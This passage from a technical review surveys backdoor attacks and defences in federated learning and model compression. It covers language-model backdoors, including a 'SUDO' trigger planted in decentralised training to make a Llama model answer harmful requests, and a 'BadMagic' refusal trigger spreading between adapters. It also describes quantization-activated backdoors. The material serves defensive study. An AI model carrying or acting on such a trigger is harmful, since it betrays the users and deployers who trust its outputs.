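Hong and colleagues' results end while the attackers are still active, so they do not show how long the backdoor would last after the attackers left. If later rounds of honest training removed it, an attacker would have to keep taking part until the server stopped training.

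### Why pruning works less well on a shared model

An owner might hope that pruning the finished model would remove any backdoor a few participants had planted. Huang and colleagues compared two small ResNets with the same kind of ordinary backdoor, one trained centrally and the other by federated learning. They pruned both by removing channels whose output was unusually sensitive to changes in their input.

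Pruning the federated model reduced attack success to about 30%, but only after clean accuracy had dropped by about 35%. The channels' sensitivities and weight sizes each fell within a narrow range, so the method had no outliers to remove. Huang and colleagues call this the poison-coupling effect because the weights that carry the backdoor are statistically similar to the others.

Averaging may be part of the cause. If an attacker raises a weight by 1.0 and nine honest participants leave it unchanged, the averaged weight rises by only 0.1, so the shared model changes in repeated small steps rather than one conspicuous one. However, Huang and colleagues compared only one model of each kind, so other differences in training could also have contributed.

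Their own defence, Lockdown, prunes during training instead of only afterwards:

1. Each participant trains only a quarter of the weights, starting from the same random selection. A mask records which weights these are.
2. After each round of local training, it drops a few of its smallest weights.
3. Before the next round, it picks up the same number of new ones, choosing those that matter most for its own data.
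4. At the end, the server deletes every weight that fewer than 20 of the 40 participants have kept.

Honest participants don't need weights that respond only to the trigger, so those weights should lose the final vote. The table shows clean accuracy and attack success as percentages when half of each attacker's data is poisoned.

| Defence and attack | Even data: accuracy | Even data: attack success | Uneven data: accuracy | Uneven data: attack success |
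|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.0 | 66.1 | 88.8 | 86.4 |
| Lockdown | 90.1 | 7.1 | 86.1 | 3.4 |
| Lockdown, attackers never change their mask | 89.9 | 63.5 | 86.8 | 86.3 |
| The same attack, with faster replacement of weights | 88.5 | 3.5 | 85.7 | 4.6 |
| Lockdown, attackers know the final mask | 89.3 | 44.7 | 86.8 | 86.3 |

Attackers who kept the starting mask defeated the standard version of Lockdown. Replacing up to 10% of the weights per round, instead of 0.01%, restored the protection, because honest participants then moved away from the weights the attackers kept. Lockdown did not stop attackers who knew which weights would survive, though Huang and colleagues think attackers could rarely learn this. The results for the two successful attacks on uneven data are identical in every column, so one set may be a copying error.

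All these backdoors were already active before the final deletion. That deletion is a form of pruning, so attackers who could predict it might use it to remove the weights that hide a backdoor, as Guo and colleagues did with the 2:4 pattern. Lockdown's results do not cover this case.

### Comparing participants' masks

Yin and colleagues also use masks, but to identify the attackers. In the kind of federated learning they study, each participant trains a pruned version of the network, so the server can compare which channels each version keeps. If two masks agree on 7 of 10 channels, their similarity is 70%.

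Across all their tests, masks from poisoned data matched those from clean data by only 58% to 80%. Some agreement arises by chance. Two random masks that each delete a share p of the channels agree on this share of them:

Chance agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

At a pruning rate of 70%, two random masks would match on 58% of their entries on average. The mask of one poisoned ResNet18 matched that of its clean counterpart on 58.25%, so it was hardly more similar to the clean mask than a random mask would be.

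To test detection, Yin and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among ten participants and poisoned a few of the subsets. The first three participants' masks matched the other seven visibly less well than those seven matched one another, which marked the three as probable attackers. The server then fine-tunes the suspects' models on its own clean data before combining them, so a false alarm only adds some computation.

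The method is promising but largely untested. The clean masks matched perfectly because they came from repeated, identical training runs. Honest participants with different data would also produce different masks, and the paper doesn't report how often the method misses attackers or flags honest participants. A harder test would use participants who hold different mixtures of classes, as hospitals might.

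Attackers could also try to imitate an honest participant's mask, since refusing to follow the mask procedure was enough to defeat the standard version of Lockdown. The server also needs each participant's mask, which secure aggregation may hide, and it needs clean data of its own. Dao and colleagues object to defences that assume such data, because federated learning is meant to keep data away from the server.

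### Language models trained by several parties

Shared training has since spread to language models, which companies or volunteers train together over the internet. *FedGraph* (2026) describes the effect of backdoors in federated fine-tuning as underexplored, and the main experiments of 2025 and 2026 use backdoors that are active at full precision. The 2021 simulation by Hong and colleagues therefore still appears to be the main evidence that a few participants can plant a backdoor that compression activates, and it covers only quantization. Evans and Tanner repeated only the version in which the attacker controls all the training. Usynin and colleagues compressed jointly trained models but used adversarial examples rather than backdoors, and *FinBack* (2025) attacks compressed updates, not a compressed final model.

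Newer work shows that averaging can offer little protection. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 participants with no central server. Each trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a fixed language model, and averaged it with the adapters of three neighbours. An attacker therefore supplied a quarter of each neighbour's average.

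One participant trained its adapter to refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic". After 24 rounds, its neighbours' models refused between 48% and 63% of such requests on average, although they had never been trained on a poisoned example. In the run that Biswas and colleagues followed most closely, the backdoor barely showed for the first ten rounds or so, then spread quickly because honest participants passed it on after picking it up.

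The proposed defence, CHORUS, has each participant test an adapter before averaging it. One test checks how readily the adapter copies a refusal shown in its prompt, and another looks for a refusal phrase it seems to have memorised. Participants who received the same adapter then share their results. CHORUS cut attack success to at most 2.2% and rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters, but training took three to four times as long. Because both tests depend on how the adapter responds during testing, a backdoor that stays dormant until quantization would probably pass unless participants also tested a quantized copy.

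Adapters can carry backdoors that compression activates. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), the attacker supplies only an adapter, does not change the base model or the quantization method, and does not know which settings the user will choose. Liu and Yan also used an adapter to plant AgentQ. In both attacks, the user installs the adapter as supplied, whereas shared training would repeatedly average it with honest adapters. Hong and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives such averaging in a small image classifier, but nobody seems to have tested this in a language model.

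Some projects split the model between participants, each of whom trains a few layers. *SENTINEL* (2026) points out that defences designed for combining updates do not work in this arrangement, though the attacks it tests interrupt training and do not plant backdoors. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues planted a backdoor in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They divided the model into four stages and gave the attacker the second, which receives only intermediate values, not the text of a prompt.

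The attacker first trained a private copy of the model, changing only that stage, to answer harmful requests that ended with the word "SUDO". During the shared training, the attacker then added a tenth of the difference every 25 steps:

New stage = current stage + 0.1 × (backdoored stage − original stage)

The finished model answered 94% of harmful requests containing the trigger, compared with about 20% for a model trained without an attack. The backdoor still worked more than 60% of the time after later safety training, but that training erased a version that the attacker had added all at once.

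Ersoy and colleagues did not compress the model, but their setup could suit an attacker who needs precise control over rounding. No honest participant holds a copy of the attacker's stage, so averaging cannot change its weights. The attacker would still have to allow for changes in the other three stages, which honest participants keep training until the end.

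## Does compressing the updates in shared training help or hinder attackers?

Update compression happens during training, unlike compression of the finished model, so it affects what an attacker can insert into the model. A hostile participant who can send only a few numbers, or one bit per weight, has less control over how the model changes. But compression also discards parts of honest participants' updates, including some that might have corrected the attacker's changes.

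### Competing for a few places

Top-k sparsification keeps the k entries of an update with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Participants can do this before sending their updates, which saves bandwidth, or the server can do it after averaging, as a filter.

Suppose ten participants train a model with five weights. Nine are honest and send the same update, which leaves the fifth weight unchanged. The tenth is an attacker who wants to raise that weight.

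| Weight | Each honest update | Attacker's update | Average | Applied with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.018 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 |

The attacker's change ranks third, so the server drops it. An attacker who sent 5.0 instead would raise the average to 0.50 and rank first, so the filter also needs clipping, which scales down any update whose length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 1, the 5.0 shrinks to 1.0, while the honest updates, with a length of 0.65, stay as they are.

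Top-k seems well suited to stopping durable backdoors. *Neurotoxin* (2022) made backdoors last longer by placing them in weights that honest participants rarely change much, where later rounds are less likely to erase them. Top-k leaves out most of those weights.

However, the server usually saves what it leaves out and adds it to the next round's average, since training would otherwise lose small but consistent honest changes. This error feedback also helps an attacker who keeps pushing the same change. If every round in the example were the same, the fifth weight would have accumulated 0.40 by the fourth round, enough to outrank the second weight's 0.36. Top-k therefore delays a persistent change that other participants' updates don't cancel, but doesn't necessarily stop it.

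### SparseFed and its guarantee

*SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) is a defence that combines clipping, top-k selection on the server and error feedback. The basic version saves no upload bandwidth, because participants still send complete updates.

They proved a limit on how far an attack can move the finished model:

R = Λ × (1 + w × c)^Λ × (ρ + 2γ)

R is the largest sum of absolute differences between the weights of the poisoned model and those of a clean one. Λ is the sum of the learning rates over all rounds, and ρ is the most the attack can change the averaged update in one round. γ is the most sparsification can change an update, and c limits how much each entry of an honest update can change for a given change in the model. Without top-k, w is the number of weights in the model and γ is zero. With top-k, w is at most 2k.

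The formula reflects how an early attack can grow. A small change to the model makes honest participants compute slightly different updates, which change the model further. Top-k limits this growth because each round changes at most k weights in the poisoned model and k in the clean one. For a classifier with 7 million weights and k = 1,000, w falls from 7 million to 2,000.

Even so, the limit is very loose. With c = 1/4, the value Panda and colleagues derive for a one-layer network, and learning rates that add up to only 2, the limit still multiplies (ρ + 2γ) by about 500,000. In addition, R measures the distance between weights, not a difference in behaviour, and small weight changes can be enough for a backdoor if they all push in the same direction. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a backdoor will fail.

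The experiments are better evidence. For the first three datasets in the table, Panda and colleagues simulated 100,000 devices, 2% of them controlled by attackers, and gave each device images from a single class. For FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, they simulated 35,000 devices, 1,000 of them controlled by attackers. The table shows the attack's success rate in per cent. All four defences include clipping, and Bulyan discards unusual updates.

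| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping only | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6 | 81.4 | 100 | Training failed |
| Bulyan | 36.2 | 81.8 | 100 | Training failed |
| SparseFed | 4.6 | 23 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

On the first three datasets, the attackers wanted the model to misclassify 500 particular images, and on FEMNIST they wanted it to classify 7s as 1s. None of these attacks added a trigger, such as a white square, to an image, so the results are only indirect evidence about attacks that do.

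The protection may also reduce accuracy by more than the 1% maximum given in the paper's text. In a separate test without attackers, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 79.8% with k = 1,000, the setting chosen for the first three datasets. With k = 50,000, it was 87.0%, close to the 88.0% for clipping alone.

### A backdoor that got through

*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) tested SparseFed against a backdoor with a real trigger. The attack, F3BA, changes a small share of the weights, chosen because they matter little to the ordinary task, and adapts the trigger to the model. Four of the 20 participants were hostile. The results in the table are percentages.

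| Rounds | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | Tiny ImageNet: attack success | Tiny ImageNet: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 76.8 | 44.7 | 9.6 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 90.5 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 4.8 |
| 75 | 99.3 | 54.4 | 87.2 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 99.8 | 57.7 | 82.8 | 11.1 |

Fang and Chen suspect that SparseFed fails because F3BA's changes are not necessarily small, so some of them make it into the top k. This is plausible, since top-k selects changes only by size, whether they are malicious or benign. But they did not check which changes got through.

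Their test was also easier for the attacker than the original one. A fifth of the participants were hostile, compared with 2% in the original. The server applied 400,000 of the roughly 11 million weight changes in a ResNet18, or about 3.6%, compared with 0.014% in Panda and colleagues' 7-million-weight classifier. The share of attackers matters. When Fang and Chen placed the same four attackers among 100 participants, with no defence, attack success after 100 rounds was 75% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on Tiny ImageNet.

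F3BA therefore shows that top-k does not reliably stop backdoors, but it does not show that top-k would fail with a very small k and few attackers. A very small k is not an obvious solution, however, because it reduces accuracy. Even with the larger k, the Tiny ImageNet model classified only 11.1% of clean images correctly, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training with no defence and no attack.

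### One vote per weight

SignSGD compresses updates more severely. Each participant sends one bit per weight, meaning "up" or "down". In the majority-vote version, the server then moves each weight one fixed step in the direction most participants chose. An attacker gains nothing by enlarging an update, because each participant has one vote per weight.

*FinBack* compared several ways of compressing updates and found that most did not protect effectively against backdoors. SignSGD was the exception, and it did not reduce accuracy much. The paper then introduced an attack that raised the backdoor success rate under SignSGD from 10% to over 90%, even with 1% of participants hostile. The attack has two versions, only one of which needs the server's cooperation. Both make small changes to neurons where the changes don't conflict with honest participants' updates.

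A simple calculation shows how so few attackers could matter. Suppose 99 honest participants have no reason to prefer either direction for a certain weight, so they vote at random, and one attacker always votes "up". The attacker's vote turns a one-vote majority for "down" into a tie in about 8% of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, the weight moves up by about 80 steps on average, while random voting alone would typically move it about 30 steps in either direction. A majority vote protects a weight well only if the honest majority consistently prefers one direction, and clean data often creates no such preference for weights that respond to a trigger.

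Park and Lee (2024), in *SignSGD with Federated Defense*, note that hostile participants considerably slow ordinary majority-vote training, in which participants vote on the sign of each update. Their version trains at the same rate however many hostile participants there are, as long as honest ones outnumber them. This guarantee covers how fast the model learns its task. It doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a backdoored model can also learn the task.

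In *Compressed Private Aggregation for Scalable and Robust Federated Learning over Massive Networks*, Lang, Shlezinger and colleagues (2023) reduce each participant's update to a few bits, from which the server counts votes for each possible value. They prove that the method protects privacy and that training converges, but show its resistance to malicious participants only by experiment.

Compression also has mixed results in vertical federated learning, where participants hold different information about the same people, as a bank and a shop might, and each trains its own part of the model. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) found that compressing the exchanged gradients worked well against two earlier backdoor attacks, VILLAIN and BASL, but gave limited protection against a new attack that needs no trigger. According to the paper, compression barely reduces the model's accuracy, so the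 attacker still has a well-trained part of the model to exploit.

### When the attacker wants to ruin the model

Much of the research on compressed updates studies attackers who want the model to fail on everything. These attackers work against the honest participants, who are all trying to improve accuracy on ordinary data. A defence can succeed by following the direction shared by most participants' updates, and measuring accuracy on clean data shows whether the defence is working.

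A backdoor attacker wants the honest training to succeed, because a useful model is more likely to reach users. The attacker only has to add a change that training on ordinary data doesn't reverse, such as a larger weight for the corner in the day-and-night classifier. Measuring accuracy on clean data would not reveal it. Stopping the attack requires either a test for the trigger or limits on changes that honest participants' updates neither reinforce nor reverse.

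Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks in Federated Learning with Compression*, found that top-k compression helped greatly against attackers who wanted to ruin accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. In a spiking network, a neuron adds up its inputs over time and sends a pulse only when the total passes a threshold, which can save energy on small devices. Twenty participants trained a spiking network and a conventional one of the same design on CIFAR-10, and each sent only the largest 10% of the values in its update. The MinMax attack keeps hostile updates close enough to the honest ones to look normal.

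| Network | Accuracy under MinMax, full updates | Accuracy under MinMax, largest 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking | 28–34% | 69–73% |
| Conventional | 37–42% | About 47% |

Both networks reached about 77% without an attack, so top-k restored most of the spiking network's accuracy but little of the conventional network's. Nguyen and colleagues observe that MinMax disturbed the largest entries of the spiking network's updates much less than the rest, but leave the reason for future work. The benefit also depended on the attack and on k. Top-k made a random-noise attack more damaging, and training failed when participants sent only 5% of their updates.

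### Ranking connections instead of changing weights

In ranking-based federated learning, participants send rankings of the network's connections instead of weight changes. The method uses the lottery-ticket idea that a large network with random weights already contains a small network that works well, so the random weights never change. Each participant ranks the connections in every layer by their importance for its own data. The server adds up each connection's positions across the rankings, and the connections with the highest totals form the final network. Rankings take less bandwidth than 32-bit weight changes, and a participant cannot scale up a ranking to gain more influence.

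Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Edges are Equally Robust*, showed that this limit protects some connections much better than others. In a layer with n connections, m hostile participants can change a connection's total by at most

m × (n − 1)

With 1,000 connections and five hostile participants, that is 4,995 points. If a connection needs 15,000 points for a place in the network, the attackers could promote one with 12,000 but not one with 5,000. Even with one hostile participant among 25, about 10% of connections were close enough to the cut-off to be vulnerable. When 40% of participants were hostile, every connection was vulnerable.

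Their attack concentrates on the vulnerable connections. They simulated 1,000 participants, 20% of them hostile, with 25 taking part in each round. On CIFAR-10, the attack cut accuracy from 85.3% to about 24%. Across all their main tests, it removed 53% of the model's original accuracy, 3.7 times as much as earlier attacks.

Those earlier attacks had reduced accuracy on handwritten digits by less than 4%, but two of them cut it by nearly half on CIFAR-10, so ranking was not a reliable defence even before the new attack. Gong and colleagues also tried filtering out participants whose chosen connections overlapped least with everyone else's. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the new attack's effect only from 72% to 65%, and it lowered accuracy by almost 10 points when there was no attack. They did not test backdoors. An attacker who can choose which connections survive might be able to plant one, but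 would also have to leave ordinary accuracy intact.

### Compression footprints

The newest proposal uses compression to identify suspicious updates. Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, compress and decompress each update and measure what changes. Their "footprint" has five parts:

- The size of the error relative to the size of the update.
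- The similarity in direction between the original and the decompressed update.
- The mean squared error.
- The change in the share of entries close to zero.
- The reduction in file size.

Top-k gives a weak footprint because several of these measures carry the same information. In the five-weight example, each honest update keeps 97.5% of its squared length, so the squared similarity in direction is 0.975 and the squared relative error is 0.025. With top-k, these two values always add up to 1.

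Shome and Eiers therefore use SZ2, a compressor that keeps errors within a set tolerance. SZ2 predicts values and stores corrections, so its errors and file sizes also depend on patterns within the update. In a CIFAR-10 test with the ALIE attack, the largest gap between honest and hostile updates on any of the five measures was 21.5 with SZ2 and 3.7 with top-k, on the same normalised scale.

Their defence, CRAFT, has the server calculate every footprint itself, because a hostile participant could report false measurements. It finds the tightest group that contains more than half of the participants and gives each update a weight according to its distance d from the centre, measured in units of the group's radius:

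weight = 1 / (1 + (2d)⁴)

An update at a quarter of the radius gets a weight of 0.94, one at the full radius gets 0.06, and one at twice the radius gets 0.004. The server then takes the weighted median of each entry across the updates.

With 9 of 25 participants hostile, CRAFT had the highest accuracy in 7 of 18 combinations of dataset and attack and came within 1.7 percentage points of the best method in the other 11. An older method, DnC, was best in eight, but it needs an estimate of the number of attackers, which a server rarely has. CRAFT only requires that the attackers be a minority.

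Shome and Eiers exclude backdoors from their study, and their results may not apply to backdoors. They argue that an attack must either change its footprint noticeably or do little damage. This makes sense for attacks on accuracy, but a backdoor can need only small, repeated changes. An attacker who also trains on ordinary images may produce an update that compresses much like an honest one. CRAFT works best when participants hold similar data. Under the MinMax attack, more uneven data reduced the separation between honest and hostile footprints from about 7 to 4, although the attackers' combined weight stayed below 1.3%.

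### Which compression resisted which attack

| Form of update compression | Resisted | Failed or helped little against |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k on the server, with clipping | Targeted misclassification without an added trigger, with 2–3% of devices hostile | F3BA, with 20% of participants hostile and a larger k |
| Top-k by participants, spiking network | MinMax | Random noise |
| Top-k by participants, conventional network | No attack clearly | MinMax and random noise |
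| SignSGD | Earlier backdoor attacks | The FinBack attack |
| Rankings | Earlier attacks on accuracy, for handwritten digits | Attacks on vulnerable connections |
| SZ2 footprints | Six attacks on accuracy | No backdoor test |
| Compressed gradients in vertical federated learning | VILLAIN and BASL | A triggerless backdoor |

The evidence supports compressing updates to save bandwidth, but not relying on compression to keep backdoors out. SignSGD has the best record against ordinary backdoors, but an attacker who controls 1% of the participants can still defeat it. None of these experiments tested backdoors that stay dormant until someone compresses the finished model. An attacker planting one needs particular weights to end up on the right side of a rounding boundary. Sign votes might hinder this, but only where honest participants consistently vote the other way.

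## Can testing and repair make a compressed model safe to deploy?

Tian and colleagues advise owners to test the compressed model. Pandey and Ye advise them to run detection tools before quantization and also to test the exact version they will deploy, at its final precision and on its final hardware. Owners need to test the model both before and after compression, but some backdoors escape detection both times. Researchers have therefore developed repairs that owners can apply without knowing whether a model contains a backdoor.

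### What each test can find

| Backdoor | Test at full precision | Test after compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Can find it | Can find it, but tools that need gradients may fail |
| Compression-activated | Finds nothing, because the backdoor is inactive | Can find it, with the same difficulty |
| Added by a tampered compression tool | Finds nothing, because the backdoor does not exist yet | Can find it, with the same difficulty |
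| Limited to images from one class | Four tools missed it | The same four tools missed it |

Testing after compression covers more kinds of attack, but the full-precision model is still worth testing. Detection tools can use gradients at full precision, so they are more likely to find an ordinary backdoor there. Most repairs for compressed models also use the full-precision model as the reference for correct behavior, so they would preserve any ordinary backdoor in it.

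Ma and colleagues recommend examining the quantized model as well, but warn that this does not guarantee that it has no backdoor. Neural Cleanse failed to flag some quantized models even though the pattern it reconstructed resembled the real trigger, a white square. Owners should therefore inspect the reconstructed patterns as well as the anomaly index.

Pandey and Ye also suggest watching for changes in accuracy, confidence and the mix of predictions after quantization. This would expose an attack that causes large changes, but most of the successful attacks on image classifiers barely changed clean accuracy.

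### Rounding some weights the other way

An attacker who relies on rounding needs to know which way each weight will round. In *Nearest is Not Dearest* (2024), Li, Cai and colleagues proposed a quantization method that removes this certainty. The method, EFRAP (error-guided flipped rounding with activation preservation), rounds some weights to the farther of the two neighbouring grid points.

Suppose a neuron with weights 0.06, 0.04 and 0.11 outputs the score for the attacker's class. The rounding step is 0.1. A clean image sets all three inputs to 1, and an image with the trigger sets them to 20, −30 and 0.

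| | Full precision | Ordinary rounding | EFRAP | Every weight flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second weight | 0.04 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Third weight | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Score on the clean image | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Score with the trigger | 0 | 2.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |

Ordinary rounding changes the first two weights by 0.04 each, which activates the backdoor. EFRAP rounds those two in the opposite direction. It keeps the ordinary rounding for the third weight because the rounding error there is only 0.01 and reversing it would change the score on clean images.

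In a real layer, EFRAP has to make this choice for thousands of weights at once. It gives each weight a number c between 0 (round down) and 1 (round up), and searches for the values that minimise

Σ e × D(c, flipped direction) + (change in the layer's output)² + Σ [1 − 4(c − ½)²]

Here e is the weight's error under ordinary rounding, and D measures how far c is from the opposite of the ordinary rounding direction. The first term therefore favours flipping the rounding direction of weights with large errors. The second keeps the layer's output on clean images close to its full-precision value. The third is zero only when c is 0 or 1, so it pushes the search towards a definite choice.

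Li and colleagues found that large errors matter most. In a ResNet18 with Ma and colleagues' backdoor, flipping the 10% of weights with the largest errors cut attack success to nearly zero, and flipping those with the smallest errors worked less well. But at 4 bits, flipping alone reduced clean accuracy to 51.5%. Adding the second term raised it to 84.4%, with an attack success rate of 1.7%.

EFRAP needs unlabelled clean images equal to 1% of the training data. Quantizing a ResNet18 for Tiny ImageNet took about 7 minutes on one graphics card.

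### Correcting each layer's output

The same group based a second repair on a side effect of these attacks. In *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) removed neurons from a backdoored ResNet18 one at a time to see which ones the backdoor depended on. Quantization noticeably shifted the outputs of those neurons, even on clean images, and shifted them more on images with the trigger. It hardly affected other neurons.

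Layer-wise activation correction reverses the shift that quantization causes in neurons' outputs. It gives the full-precision and quantized versions of a layer the same inputs, adjusts the quantized layer's weights until the outputs match as closely as possible, then repeats the process for the next layer. If a neuron outputs 2.0 at full precision and 2.3 after quantization, the correction moves the output back towards 2.0.

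An additional step slightly alters the inputs so that their average and spread match values stored in the full-precision model during training. The attacker trained that model on poisoned images too, so matching them makes clean inputs a little more like poisoned ones. In one test, the step lowered the remaining attack success rate from 2.2% to 1.6% and made the results much more consistent.

The table compares both repairs on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages.

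| Attack and precision | Attack success, no repair | EFRAP | Activation correction | Clean accuracy, no repair | EFRAP | Activation correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, 8 bits | 99.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 88.6 | 91.5 | 91.4 |
| Hong and colleagues, 8 bits | 99.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 91.7 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Ma and colleagues, 8 bits | 99.1 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 85.2 | 86.5 | 85.8 |
| Tian and colleagues, 4 bits | 99.5 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 90.3 | 90.9 | 92.7 |
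| Hong and colleagues, 4 bits | 100 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 88.6 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Ma and colleagues, 4 bits | 96.7 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 81.3 | 85.2 | 84.7 |

On Tiny ImageNet, both repairs left the attack success rate at or below 4.3%. Clean accuracy rose in every case, probably because both methods also reduce ordinary rounding damage. The group suggests another reason, that the backdoor had been using some of the quantized model's limited capacity.

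The results for Ma and colleagues' attack are somewhat uncertain because the repairs may not have been tested against the attack at its best. The attacked 8-bit model had a clean accuracy of 85.2% in these tests, compared with 93.5% in the original paper.

EFRAP replaces the owner's quantization method, while activation correction can follow any method. Activation correction uses more images than EFRAP, equal in number to 5% of the training data, but they don't need labels. In one test, it worked even though every image contained the trigger, because the full-precision model responds to those images correctly and the method copies its response. For the same reason, neither method would remove an ordinary backdoor, which is already active in the full-precision model.

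The group also tested attackers who knew about the repairs. One attacker trained a backdoor to activate when every weight rounds the wrong way. The backdoor succeeded 98.6% of the time when all the weights were rounded that way, but 1.7% of the time under EFRAP, which reverses the rounding of only some weights. Another attacker trained the layers to give similar outputs before and after quantization, and activation correction cut that attack's success rate from 99.6% to 1.7%. A harder test would let the attacker simulate the repair during training, as Hong and colleagues simulated rounding.

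### Repairing a language model

Language models are harder to repair this way because they produce text one token at a time. A small error in one layer changes the input to later layers, and an error in one token affects the tokens that follow. *ReQOR* measures the error each layer introduces on its own. It runs the quantized model on 50 ordinary prompts, gives the full-precision and quantized versions of each layer the same input, and records the difference between their outputs.

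It then finds the directions in which those differences are largest and restores the full-precision output along them:

repaired output = quantized output + P × (full-precision output − quantized output)

P keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions. Suppose a layer outputs (1.0, 2.0) at full precision and (1.4, 2.1) after quantization. If the repair covers only the first number, the output becomes (1.0, 2.1). The owner stores the correction as a small adapter, so the repaired model runs without the full-precision model. Building the adapter requires no training.

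The table shows attack success rates in per cent for the 2026 attack based on contrastive learning. The ranges cover four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, with each model's rate averaged over one 8-bit and two 4-bit formats.

| Behaviour | Quantized, no repair | Repair with 32 directions per layer | Repair with all recorded directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning the brand | 54.9–99.3 | 0 | 0 |
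| Refusing harmless requests | 33.6–100 | 0–11.8 | 0–11.3 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 88.2–91.7 | 0–3.6 | 0–1.1 |

Across all the attacks in the main tests, the smaller repair raised scores on the MMLU exam by 0.5 to 2.3 points compared with the unrepaired quantized models. It increased average memory use from 2.81 to 2.90 GiB. The smaller repair is more practical than the full repair, which needed 4.90 GiB. That is about the same as an uncompressed 16-bit model, so the full repair largely defeats the purpose of quantizing.

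ReQOR also worked against Zhan and colleagues' outlier attack, cutting its average success rate from 68.2% to 6.9% with the smaller repair and 0.3% with the full one. QuantGuard, which chooses rounding directions much as EFRAP does, left the success rate at 69.4%. Changing the rounding direction helps little when an outlier has widened the spacing between grid values. If the spacing is 1.0, a weight of 0.3 can only become 0 or 1, and neither is close to the original.

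Most of the attacks in these tests make the quantized model misbehave on ordinary prompts, so the repair can use ordinary prompts to find the relevant differences. An AgentQ agent, however, misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger phrase. If the relevant differences appear only with that phrase, 50 ordinary prompts could miss them. The paper leaves open whether the method would stop an attack designed to show little difference on harmless inputs.

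### Why random noise gave opposite results

Adding random noise to the weights before quantizing is a much simpler repair and needs no data or training. Ma and colleagues recommend it, but Hong and colleagues found that it left their backdoor almost intact.

| | Ma and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks, on CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 and VGG16 | ResNet18 |
| Attack | Two stages, with limits on how far each weight can move | One stage, with simulated rounding |
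| Size of the noise | A range of sizes | The same as the rounding errors |
| Attack success after quantization | Fell, rose again, then fell along with clean accuracy | About 99% |

In Ma and colleagues' experiment, a little noise changed many of the stored integers by 1, which disrupted the backdoor without noticeably affecting clean accuracy. More noise restored the backdoor by cancelling the retraining that had hidden it, and even the full-precision model began to respond to the trigger. Still more noise damaged the whole network.

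The type of attack probably explains much of the disagreement. In Ma and colleagues' attack, retraining can push many weights up against their limits. A weight held just below 0.35 rounds to 0.3, but about half of all random changes, however small, will push it over the boundary so that it rounds to 0.4. Hong and colleagues' method has no such limits, so its weights are less likely to collect at the boundaries. Li and colleagues' results with flipped weights fit this explanation, because the weights with the largest rounding errors are nearest a boundary.

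The size of the noise also matters, and Hong and colleagues tested only noise as large as the rounding errors. The two studies also used different networks, and neither tested both attacks on the same network.

The *ReQOR* experiments support both parts of this explanation. Three of the attacks they tested on language models limit how far each weight can move. Against these, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 cut average attack success to 11% or less in every combination of model, attack and behaviour. With a tenth of that noise, success was as high as 47.6%, and ten times as much noise severely damaged the models. Against the outlier attack, noise of 0.001 lowered success only from 68.2% to 58.7%, probably because it was too small to move many weights across the wider steps.

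Noise can therefore remove some compression-activated backdoors, but only at the right strength. Finding that strength requires measuring attack success, which an owner can't do without knowing the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

### Does a full-precision repair survive compression?

If a repair moves a weight from 0.30 to 0.32 and the rounding step is 0.1, quantization returns the weight to 0.3. The owner would see a repaired model at full precision, but the deployed model would be unchanged. Ma and colleagues' second stage deliberately makes changes that rounding erases, and an owner who makes only small repairs could do the same by accident.

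Quantization can undo much of the effect of unlearning, in which developers retrain a language model to forget particular material. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested unlearning methods that also try to preserve the model's general abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the material at full precision but 83% after 4-bit quantization. These methods change the weights very little, so quantization rounds many weights to the same values as before unlearning.

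For ordinary backdoors, the closest test is that same second stage, which retrains a model until its active backdoor stops working at full precision. When Ma and colleagues did not fully enforce the limits on a ResNet18's weights, the attack success rate in the quantized version also fell. A repair can therefore carry over to the 8-bit model if the weights are free to change. But this retraining used images containing the trigger, which an owner would not have.

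Owners are more likely to fine-tune on clean data. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a whole ResNet18 on a small part of its training data, their backdoor's success rate after quantization fell to about 10% or 11%, the level expected by chance. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on labelled clean images equal to 5% of the training data, then quantized them. The table shows the resulting attack success rates in per cent.

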